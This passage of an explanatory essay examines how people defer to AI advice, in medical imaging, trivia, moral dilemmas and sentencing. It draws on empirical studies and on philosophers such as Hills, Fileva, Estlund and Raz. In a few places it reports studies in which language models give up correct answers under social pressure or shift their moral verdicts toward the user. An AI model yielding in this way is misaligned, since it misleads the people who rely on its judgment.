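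The very experienced radiologists also made the opposite error, departing from almost a fifth of the correct suggestions. If they did the same with a system that was right 90 percent of the time, they would be right on only 79 percent of scans (0.9 × 82.3 + 0.1 × 45.5). They would lose 16 percentage points by rejecting good suggestions and only 5 by failing to correct bad ones. Their review would improve on the system only if the system was right less than about 72 percent of the time. This is a rough estimate, since radiologists might reject fewer suggestions from a system they knew to be that accurate. A small difference on the rating scale also may not affect a patient's treatment.

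A system can also mislead doctors by failing to mark something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small and included many AI errors by design.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them advice containing deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course helped. The problem also arises with human advice. When researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, it reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount.

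Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the habit of rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. The doctors in Goh's trial may have shown it by dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers of varying accuracy and confidence. The participants adapted to the advisers but still made less use of good advice than they could have.

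Rejecting good advice can be reasonable. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a lie-detection task in which people saw verdicts from an AI system that was right either 54 or 89 percent of the time. In such a task, someone who thinks accusing an honest person is worse than believing a liar has a reason to reject some accusations that are probably true.

### Giving up "I don't know"

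A doctor who admits to being unsure can order another test instead of guessing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

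In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6 percent. The AI failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using wrong answers saved from the first. This time, those without AI declined 44 percent of the questions and those who could ask it declined 3 percent.

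The other three experiments, which the paper numbers 2 to 4, added money. Half of the participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 3 reminded them of this before every question, and Study 4 displayed the advice automatically. In this table, each pair of figures gives the result without AI and then with it:

| Study | People | Money at stake | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
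|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Without money at stake, average accuracy across these three studies fell from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. Study 2 also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100. When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no evidence that it did.

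Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments can separate deference from the benefits of good advice. The fall in accuracy shows that people followed the advice even on questions they would otherwise have got right. But the participants had no way of knowing how bad the advice was. The researchers found that leading models such as GPT-5.5 often answered five of the six questions correctly, so someone used to those models had some reason to expect good advice.

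The design cannot show whether access to AI makes people less accurate overall, because that depends on how often the advice is right. If people answered 90 percent of questions correctly when the advice was right, access to the AI would raise their accuracy as long as it was right on more than about 23 percent of the questions. If a wrong answer were penalized as much as a right one was rewarded, the threshold would be about 39 percent, because people who decline to answer avoid some of those penalties. Both thresholds are low, but the AI would have to be right much more often where a wrong answer does serious harm. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

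People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who answered the questions unaided were right only 47 percent of the time, so participants had little knowledge of their own against which to check the model. A doctor who learns what happened to only a few of her patients may have similar trouble telling whether an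 AI's advice is good.

### Showing the reasoning

Many AI systems now display their reasoning, or a summary of it, before they answer. This might help users find mistakes, or it might make wrong answers more convincing. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, argues that phrases such as "I revise that assumption" make a system seem to think. According to the paper, seeing the reasoning does not necessarily make users defer more, because they also have to believe that the system knows more than they do. The paper cites a study in which some participants saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

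Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the effect directly. They showed high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers, and everyone earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The middle column follows from the paper's other figures:

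| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that seeing an AI's reasoning makes people more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against an answer helped people tell whether it was right. Their figures do not fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw no explanation, but wrong answers only 2 points more often. They also judged correctly as often as people who saw arguments on both sides. With about 200 judgments per group, a difference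 of a few points could easily be due to chance. Still, arguments on both sides look like the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning contained errors. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026), Teng, Tan and colleagues gave 111 medical students correct explanations, misleading ones or none. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve them.

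### Deference in ordinary conversations

Experiments show what people do when researchers choose the questions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and classified them by patterns such as "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as an authority over them.

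According to Anthropic's summary, this was severe in about 1 conversation in 3,900 (roughly 400 in the sample) and mild in about 1 in 175 (roughly 8,600). In severe cases, users called Claude "Master" or asked its permission for everyday decisions. Treating Claude as an expert in some area counted as mild. About 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence on Claude.

These figures do not measure how often people defer to AI, since a user who reads a diagnosis, believes it and closes the window might not be counted. The classifications are also imprecise. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels, and in some flagged conversations users made Claude call them "Master", rather than the reverse. Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference harmful in itself, but they worry about cases where it leads people to false beliefs or to judgments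 and actions that do not fit their own values.

Developers may find it hard to discover such cases from user feedback. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users had apparently acted on advice from Claude that went against their values, but not when they had come to believe something false.

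### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. The main evidence is from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. As Sánchez reports, they compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the fall.

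The Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the AI system GI Genius. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies before they used the system and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss or gain among the seven inexperienced doctors either, although three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period.

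This makes a loss as large as the Polish one look less likely, but the two studies measured different things. In an earlier trial, most of the extra adenomas doctors found with AI were 5 millimetres or smaller. If doctors had become worse at spotting those, the Norwegian measure would mostly have missed it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better performance later on for doctors who learn with AI from the start, but it covered only six doctors.

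Sharma and colleagues compare harmless loss of skill to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS. A doctor who reviews an AI system's readings still needs her skill, however. If her accuracy fell from 70 to 60 percent, the scans that only she got right would drop from 7 in a hundred to 6, so the highest accuracy the two could reach together would barely change. But the scans that only the system got right would rise from 27 to 36, giving her many more chances to overrule a correct reading.

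### Measuring whether review helps

To find out whether a doctor's review of an AI system's answers helps, researchers need to record, for each case, her judgment before she sees the system's answer, the answer itself, her final decision, and the true diagnosis, ideally from a biopsy or long follow-up. They can then count how many of the system's errors she corrected and how many of its correct answers she changed to wrong ones.

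They should count missed cancers and needless biopsies separately, because a review that slightly lowers overall accuracy may still be worthwhile if it catches enough cancers. They should also separate the results by type of patient. In the earlier example, where the system did badly on patients with cirrhosis, the doctor's review would help those patients and harm the others, so a hospital could ask her to review only the scans of patients with cirrhosis.

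The system's errors should be about as frequent in the study as in practice. People may watch a system closely if it is wrong on 12 scans in 40, but pay less attention if it is wrong on 4 in 40. But realistic error rates require large studies. Suppose again that the doctor overrules the system on 6 scans in a hundred and is right on 4 of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that she is right more than half the time when she overrules it, researchers would need about 70 such cases, and therefore more than 1,100 scans.

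Loss of skill takes longer to measure. Sánchez suggests that hospitals evaluate regular checks of how well doctors perform without AI, along with records of how often they overrule it. How often a doctor overrules the system doesn't show whether her judgment is good, because a doctor who does so on 6 percent of scans could be correcting its mistakes or adding her own.

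## Whether an AI system can be an authority on moral questions

Suppose the biopsy confirms cancer, and the patient's daughter asks the doctor not to tell him. Nobody would find it strange if the doctor asked a chatbot how patients usually cope with such news and believed a well-supported answer. It would be stranger if she concluded that hiding the diagnosis is wrong only because the chatbot said so. People react similarly to human advisers. We routinely believe chemists about chemistry, but someone who thinks eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest said so seems to have missed something, and philosophers have argued for about two decades over what.

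### Why moral deference seems odd

Relying on someone else's moral judgment is often unobjectionable. If a colleague who has known the patient for years says it would be cruel to tell him today, the doctor may believe her colleague, who knows more about the patient's state of mind. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, calls this impure deference, because it rests on the adviser's knowledge of non-moral facts. Deference is pure if the two know the same facts and the doctor still takes the colleague's word for what is right.

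Pessimists object to pure moral deference. Fileva defends a moderate pessimism, which holds that there is a presumption against such deference but that good reasons can override it. There is no such presumption against deferring on ordinary factual questions. You may let a friend work out the tip because you don't feel like doing it, but that would be a poor reason to let the friend decide whether you think a war is just.

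In a much-discussed example from Paulina Sliwa, Sam sees a child drowning but hesitates because a rescue would ruin his expensive new suit. He phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Alison Hills would say that Sam may know what to do but does not understand why. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains that he therefore does not act for the reasons that make the rescue right, and that he might need to phone again if the next person drowning were an adult.

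Robert Howell's explanation is about character. In a 2014 article, he imagined an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question, and argued that people who relied on it could act well without having or developing the virtues. A generous person notices when others need help and wants to give it, and an app's verdict cannot supply that awareness or desire.

Fileva rejects both explanations because we let people rely on gut feelings they cannot explain. Many people are sure that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, but can't say how this differs from diverting the trolley towards him. They lack understanding, and relying on a hunch is not especially virtuous, yet few of us tell them to give up the belief. Fileva argues instead that we treat morality as a shared project, rather like voting. On this view, everyone has a duty to contribute their own judgment,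 because a community that consults many people's moral judgments is more likely to find the truth than one that follows a few. In physics, by contrast, polling everyone would not help. Fileva accepts that this account describes the commitments of modern Western societies, and that communities which defer to scripture or to elders see moral judgment differently.

Optimists think moral deference can be entirely proper. David Enoch argues that when the stakes are high, getting the answer right matters more than reaching it yourself. Someone who relies on their own judgment about a war, knowing that a friend's is more reliable, exposes other people to a greater risk of injustice to preserve their own independence. Sliwa thinks Sam's fault is that he needs to ask at all. There is also something wrong with a man who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 only because a friend told him, but that doesn't make it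 wrong to believe friends about arithmetic. Fileva replies that we also disapprove of deferring to others on hard moral questions, where not knowing the answer is nothing to be ashamed of.

Enoch's argument is hard to reject when a mistake would harm other people. But it depends on knowing whose judgment is more reliable, and most of the discussion below is about whether anyone could know this about a machine.

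### What changes when the adviser is a machine

Hills's worry applies to a chatbot's verdict as much as to a friend's, but only if the user stops at the verdict. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that being told something can produce understanding when that understanding draws heavily on the listener's own beliefs. Suppose the chatbot points out that the father is about to spend his savings on a house he may not live to use. The doctor may then see for herself why he needs to know. Her belief no longer depends on the chatbot, so the chatbot need not be sincere or understand anything. Howell's worry, however, becomes more practical, because Google Morals now more or less exists and is easier to consult than a friend.

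Fileva's argument changes the most when the adviser is an AI system, because one model can advise millions of people. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no moral question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If all of them instead adopt the answer of one adviser that is right 90 percent of the time, each person will be right far more often, but the majority will be right only 90 percent of the time. The example overstates the accuracy of a majority vote, since people who grow up in the same society share many moral mistakes. Still, it shows how deference that is sensible for each person could be bad for the group.

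Some evidence suggests that models would narrow the range of moral views. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models' judgments of real dilemmas with people's. The models agreed with people when people agreed with each other, but when people disagreed, the models relied on a narrower set of values and missed much of the variety in people's views. Prompting the models to consider more values substantially reduced this gap.

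### Advisers that leave the values to the user

Some philosophers have proposed artificial moral advisers that would not tell people what to value. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu suggested one that would take the user's own moral principles, gather the relevant facts and work out what the principles imply. A user who cares about animal welfare but has no time to research farms could ask it which eggs to buy. If the doctor told the adviser that patients should control their own care, it might answer that hiding the diagnosis violates this principle unless the father has said he would rather not know.

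This adviser doesn't need a theory of which principles are correct. It can be wrong about the facts or about what follows from the principles, and people can check both. But people's principles are vague and conflict with one another. The doctor probably also believes in sparing people pointless distress, and if she has never decided how much this matters compared with honesty, the adviser must either ask her or decide for her. The adviser would also help a cruel person be cruel more consistently, unless its designers set limits, which would reflect their values rather than the user's.

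In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that questions users about their reasons, points out inconsistencies, and leaves the conclusion to them. It might ask the doctor whether she would want her own diagnosis hidden, and whether the daughter is protecting her father or herself. This answers Hills and Howell well, because the user does the thinking. But it would frustrate someone who has to decide in five minutes, and the choice of questions can also steer people. Asking first about the father's distress could lead the doctor to a different conclusion than asking first about his plans.

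### Why high ratings do not show good judgment

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice use a general-purpose system that will give them a verdict if they want one. In a 2025 paper, Danica Dillion and colleagues had Americans rate advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024, and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

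This shows that people liked the advice, not that it was right. In two later experiments, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) showed people advice that GPT-4o had written for either side of everyday dilemmas. On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated the quality of the unselfish advice at 79 and the selfish advice at 39. They were probably rating the conclusion as much as the reasoning.

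Tone also affects how people rate moral advice. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had a model rewrite comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The rewritten comments acknowledged the asker's point of view but still told them that they were in the wrong. This raised the comments' ratings by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Kinder wording does not make a moral judgment more correct, though tone may explain less of Dillion's result, because a newspaper column is more polite than Reddit.

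The philosopher Joshua May told the UAB Reporter (2026) that talk of moral expertise "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". May co-wrote *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a plan for better tests that researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in February 2026. The roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter morally. A model could perform well by repeating what it has read about a famous dilemma, so the roadmap calls for cases that no model has seen, and for versions of each case that differ in one detail. For example, the verdict on a lie should depend on whether it was part of a surprise party, but not on whether it was told on a Monday. The roadmap also calls for tests suited to different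 cultures, since moral norms vary.

### Tests of moral reasoning

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They placed irrelevant short stories or pictures, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. An unpleasant story made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the decent option in easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Gemma 3 4B became 48 points more likely to call other people's behaviour wrong. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. But three of the four main models were tiny, and the effects were consistently smaller for the fourth, GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

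Newer and larger models seem steadier. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a thousand short cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features. They then added irrelevant details, unrelated chats or the stories Shaw's team had used. The number of features the models listed often changed, but the content stayed much the same. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases.

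This does not quite contradict Shaw and colleagues, because a model might list the same considerations and still reach a different verdict. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases using themes from Claude Opus 4.6, so two of the models were tested on cases they had helped create. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model would look perfectly stable if it gave the same bland list every time.

Researchers also dispute how fully models identify the relevant considerations in a moral dilemma. The MoReBench benchmark scores models' analyses of dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers, and leading models cover only 60 to 75 percent of the points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this scoring is unfair because a good answer does not mention every possible consideration. When they asked models to write their own checklists, as the philosophers had done, those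 by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points.

Their figures for weaker models make this result less encouraging. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either listing moral considerations is easy, or the automated judge scored leniently. The open-ended answers separated the models much better, with the three leading ones scoring 68 to 72 percent and the small ones 54 to 58. Listing honesty, distress and the father's plans is the easier part of the doctor's problem. She also has to decide which matters most, and a checklist gives little evidence of how well a model does that.

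An adviser should also keep its position when someone pressures it without giving a good reason to change. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models gave up wrong answers 40 percent of the time and right answers 32 percent of the time. On moral questions, both figures were 37 percent, which Kim and Flanigan interpret as a sign that the models yield regardless of whether the pressure is helpful.

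A simpler explanation is that the test could not have produced any other result. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers 50.3 percent of the time, about the same as flipping a coin, and GPT-4o did worse than a model with one billion parameters. If a model's answers bear no relation to the answer key, it has no basis for responding differently to pressure towards the key and pressure away from it. The models were also fairly old, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. The result shows that they often gave in, but not that they are worse at recognizing good moral advice than good factual advice.

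Isley and colleagues tested newer models for a different bias, favouring the person who asks. They presented each Reddit conflict twice, in the poster's own words and as a neutral account by a third party. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all from 2026, blamed the poster about equally in both versions. Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, was somewhat gentler with posters who spoke for themselves. When the researchers instructed Claude and Gemini to be more receptive, the models' verdicts also shifted towards the user. The verdicts did not shift when the models first settled on one and then revised only the wording.

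The philosopher Seth Lazar judges in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. This is plausible for noticing what matters in a written case, and none of these studies covers the even stronger models of autumn 2026. But Lazar distinguishes recognizing moral reasons from acting on them, and these tests mostly concern recognition.

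### Following the verdict rather than the reasons

Whether good moral reasoning helps users depends partly on whether they pay attention to it. Landes, Francis and Everett studied this in three experiments with people in the UK, using a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The dilemmas were ordinary. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online.

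In the first experiment, 189 people read advice on six dilemmas before saying what should be done. Some read selfish advice and others unselfish advice. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a fictional philosopher with a PhD, though GPT-4o had written all of it. The direction of the advice moved people's answers by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their answers.

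In the second experiment, 490 people tried out an adviser called AdviceAI before it advised them on a dilemma they had already answered. Half of them tried a version that the researchers had instructed to be useless. When asked how to deal with teammates who did no work, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. People rated this version much worse. Yet when it then gave sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as those who had used the good version.

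The third experiment tested whether giving reasons changed the advice's influence. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people, with good reasons, with no reasons beyond a restatement of the situation, or with absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and resent being sold cheaply. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice without reasons. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, while advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it, so the safer conclusion is that absurd reasons weakened the advice.

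They conclude that people defer to each piece of advice if it seems good enough, which is close to what Hills fears. Another possible explanation is that the "good reasons" may have added little to the restated dilemma, since everyone already knows why $300 is better than $200. People might respond more to a consideration that had never occurred to them. The stakes were also low and the dilemmas imaginary. Even so, the second experiment is worrying, because people had just seen strong evidence that the adviser was bad and did not use it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues on factual questions, people learned to discount a bad adviser once they found out the right answers, but nobody can tell them the right answer about the uncle.

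### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers have to decide how readily their systems should give moral verdicts. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Claude should approach moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open factual questions, and remain uncertain between moral theories instead of applying one mechanically. On issues such as abortion, where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ, Claude should by default present the arguments fairly and not volunteer an opinion. If asked for one, it may decline while acknowledging that it has a view. But it should not be deliberately vague to avoid controversy, or pretend that a question is balanced when it isn't.

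Anthropic also wants Claude to help people reason for themselves, partly because it talks to so many people that its opinions could have an outsized influence on society. Fileva has a similar concern. The policy seems to let Claude tell the doctor what it thinks about the daughter's request, which is a private dilemma rather than a political controversy. Some questions are both, such as whether to help a dying relative end their life.

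If Landes and colleagues are right, adding an explanation to a verdict does little to make users think for themselves, since they mostly follow the verdict. An AI system might do better to discuss the considerations first and give a verdict only when asked, though their experiments did not test this.

### A track record without an answer key

The track-record argument for deference requires evidence that the adviser is right more often than the person asking. Biopsies can provide that evidence for the liver system, but no test will show whether the doctor should have told the father, so it is unclear what a moral track record could consist of.

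One way to judge an AI system's moral answers is by whether they agree with people's considered judgments. Most existing tests measure this, according to *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar. It works where nearly everyone agrees, but people rarely need advice on those cases, and harder cases have no single judgment to match. In Isley's study, participants disagreed 27 percent of the time even when Reddit's top comment and a model both blamed the poster. Widely shared judgments can also be wrong. In a society that accepted slavery, a system would have scored well for accepting it too. Testing whether a model trained only on texts from that time would condemn slavery still measures agreement, but with today's opinion.

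Consistency is another possible test. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes to measure competence by structural conditions, without comparing models to people. Inconsistency is a good reason to distrust an adviser. For example, we would have reason to distrust Claude if its verdict on the daughter's request depended on a smell in the corridor. But consistency doesn't show that an adviser's moral judgments are right, since a fanatic can be perfectly consistent.

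Lazar holds that tests of moral competence should not assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers, because people in liberal democracies reasonably disagree about deep moral questions. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) accordingly scores the steps of moral reasoning, including whether a model notices that it needs more information. Such scoring is a sensible way to find good advisers, but it gives less support for deferring to them. Two excellent judges can hear the same case and reach opposite verdicts, so showing that someone reasons well does not show that you should replace your verdict with theirs.

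Whether an AI system can be a moral authority depends partly on whether there are moral facts. Sarah McGrath has suggested that our reluctance to defer on moral questions shows that we tacitly doubt there are. If there are none, an adviser can be more reliable than you only about non-moral facts and about what your own values imply, as Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed adviser would be. If there are moral facts, a machine could be an authority on them, but we would struggle to find out that it was. Success on easy cases would be some evidence, much as a doctor who is right about obvious tumours is more likely to be right about faint ones. But it would be weak evidence if hard moral cases involve something that easy ones don't, such as a conflict between values.

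Much useful advice doesn't depend on whether an AI system can be a moral authority. A chatbot might suggest that the doctor ask the father how much he wants to know about his results, and whether he would like his daughter to hear them first. If the doctor had only considered telling him or keeping quiet, she could recognize this as a better option without knowing whether the chatbot had ever been right about anything. If the father then says he wants to know everything and the daughter still objects, the doctor may want a verdict on what to do. But she has no evidence comparable to the liver system's test results that the chatbot's judgment is better than her own.

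## Being right and having the right to decide

Suppose the father learns that he has cancer and refuses an operation that would probably cure it. His doctor thinks he is making a mistake, and every AI system she consults recommends the operation. They are probably right, but she still isn't allowed to operate. He has the right to decide because it is his body, and that right doesn't depend on his medical judgment.

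Public decisions are harder because they bind people who never agreed to them. Offenders do not choose their sentences, and a disabled person who needs a benefit cannot apply to another government instead. If an AI system could sentence offenders or allocate benefits more accurately than officials do, that would be a reason to let it decide, but it might not be enough to give it the right to.

### From expert to boss

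In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He defines authority as the moral power to put people under a duty by commanding them, which is different from epistemic authority. His reply to anyone who makes this inference is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's knowledge gives patients a reason to follow her advice, but her right to treat them comes mainly from their consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so its authority must have some other basis.

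Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know which, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. Suppose one religion is true, so that its followers know things that matter for politics. If knowledge gave a right to rule, they could rule everyone else, including people who reasonably but mistakenly doubt the religion. Estlund rejects this because he thinks a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which include many mistaken views but not racist or vicious ones.

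Accuracy still matters to Estlund. If fairness were all that counted, we could replace elections with coin flips, because no one has more influence than anyone else over a coin flip. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but only because trials tend to reach the truth. Estlund therefore favours the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around too. He argued that if it is arrogant to rule others because you know better, it is surely more arrogant to rule them when you don't. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), also in Cato Unbound, he added that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". Caplan is right that numbers alone are a poor claim to rule, but Estlund does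 not rely on them alone. He requires a procedure that people can accept and that tends to get things right.

On this view, a sentencing system's excellent record does not entitle it to sentence anyone. But a parliament could give it that power, as it does to judges, and if the system were as acceptable as a judge, Estlund's own standard would favour whichever was more accurate. Much then depends on whether people can reasonably doubt the system's record. The law lists the conditions for receiving benefits, and auditors can investigate a sample of cases thoroughly to see who was entitled. Researchers can count how many sentenced people reoffend, but a sentence also reflects how much punishment someone deserves, and reasonable people disagree about that.

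Existing tools fall well short of the imagined one. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, was about as accurate as people recruited online.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify a person in subjecting their will to someone else's. His main answer is that obeying is justified when you follow the reasons you already have better by obeying than by judging for yourself. *The Service Conception* calls this the normal justification thesis, and Zagzebski extended it to belief. Raz adds that the matter must be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for yourself. This second condition may leave the decision with the father, since choosing his own treatment may matter more for him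 than choosing the best one.

In the benefits case, the thesis gives the system authority over the official. She already has a duty to pay everyone who qualifies and nobody else, and working out each case for herself has little value. If she fulfils that duty better by following the system, she should follow it.

It is much less clear that the thesis gives a sentencing system authority over the offender. He may have reasons to accept a just punishment, but the state does not imprison him to help him act on those reasons. Raz's view could imply that a judge ought to follow the system without settling whether the state may imprison someone based on its output.

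*Political Authority and Expertise* reports a broader objection from Stephen Darwall, that Raz does not separate expertise from legitimate authority clearly enough. A financial adviser might manage your savings far better than you do. You would be foolish to ignore her, but she has no standing to order you to save.

*Authority and Expertise* raises a difficulty on Raz's own terms. Obeying experts helps people only if they can reliably tell who the experts are, and citizens who disagree about this have reason to obey different experts. This may be less of a problem for an AI system than for a wise official, because outsiders can test the system.

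Raz and Estlund disagree most clearly about a citizen who could find out that the system is better but reasonably doubts it. On Raz's view, the system may still have authority over her if she would do better by following it. Estlund thinks her doubt can be enough to prevent it from having authority over her, even if she is wrong.

### Owning the decision

Neither view rules out a parliament voting to let a machine sentence offenders. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) opposes this even if the machine always agrees with human experts. She argues that when life or liberty is at stake, respect requires "a moral agent owning the decision".

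Susienka draws on Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which we owe to people as people, however they have behaved. A judge shows it by endorsing a sentence for this particular defendant, aware of what it will do to his life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. Someone who merely reads out a system's answer does not bear it, and the defendant loses something even if the answer is correct. Sending everyone to the same machine would treat them equally, but no one would have shown them recognition respect.

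Susienka accepts that AI systems are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. She denies that they can take responsibility, partly because they do not share human vulnerability. Even if they could, she doubts that people should hand them duties that belong to a relationship, such as a judge's duty to a defendant. She also thinks deciding is good for those who decide. A judge who must impose a harsh sentence in person has a chance to ask whether the law is too harsh, and a society that automates sentencing loses many such chances.

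Her objection to systems that judge people by statistics about similar people is weaker. She says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but if that were true, the doctor would learn nothing about her patient from the liver system's reading. Judges also generalize from earlier cases when they expect a defendant with a steady job to turn up for trial. A good judge, though, can also change her mind when the defendant tells her something nobody thought to record.

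### The people a worse decision harms

The strongest reply to Susienka is that people also have a claim to the correct decision. If a judge jails a man whom a more accurate system would have released, the man is wronged too, perhaps more seriously.

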